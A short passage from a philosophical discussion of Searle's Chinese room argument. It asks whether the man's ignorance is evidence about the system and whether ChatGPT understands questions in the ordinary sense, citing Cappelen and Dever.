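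The disagreement therefore depends on whether the man's ignorance is evidence about the system. Cappelen and Dever advise their readers to ignore the Chinese room. If they are right, ChatGPT may well understand questions in the ordinary sense, and a defender of the split who accepted Searle's conclusion and claimed only a functional sense of "understand" conceded more than necessary.
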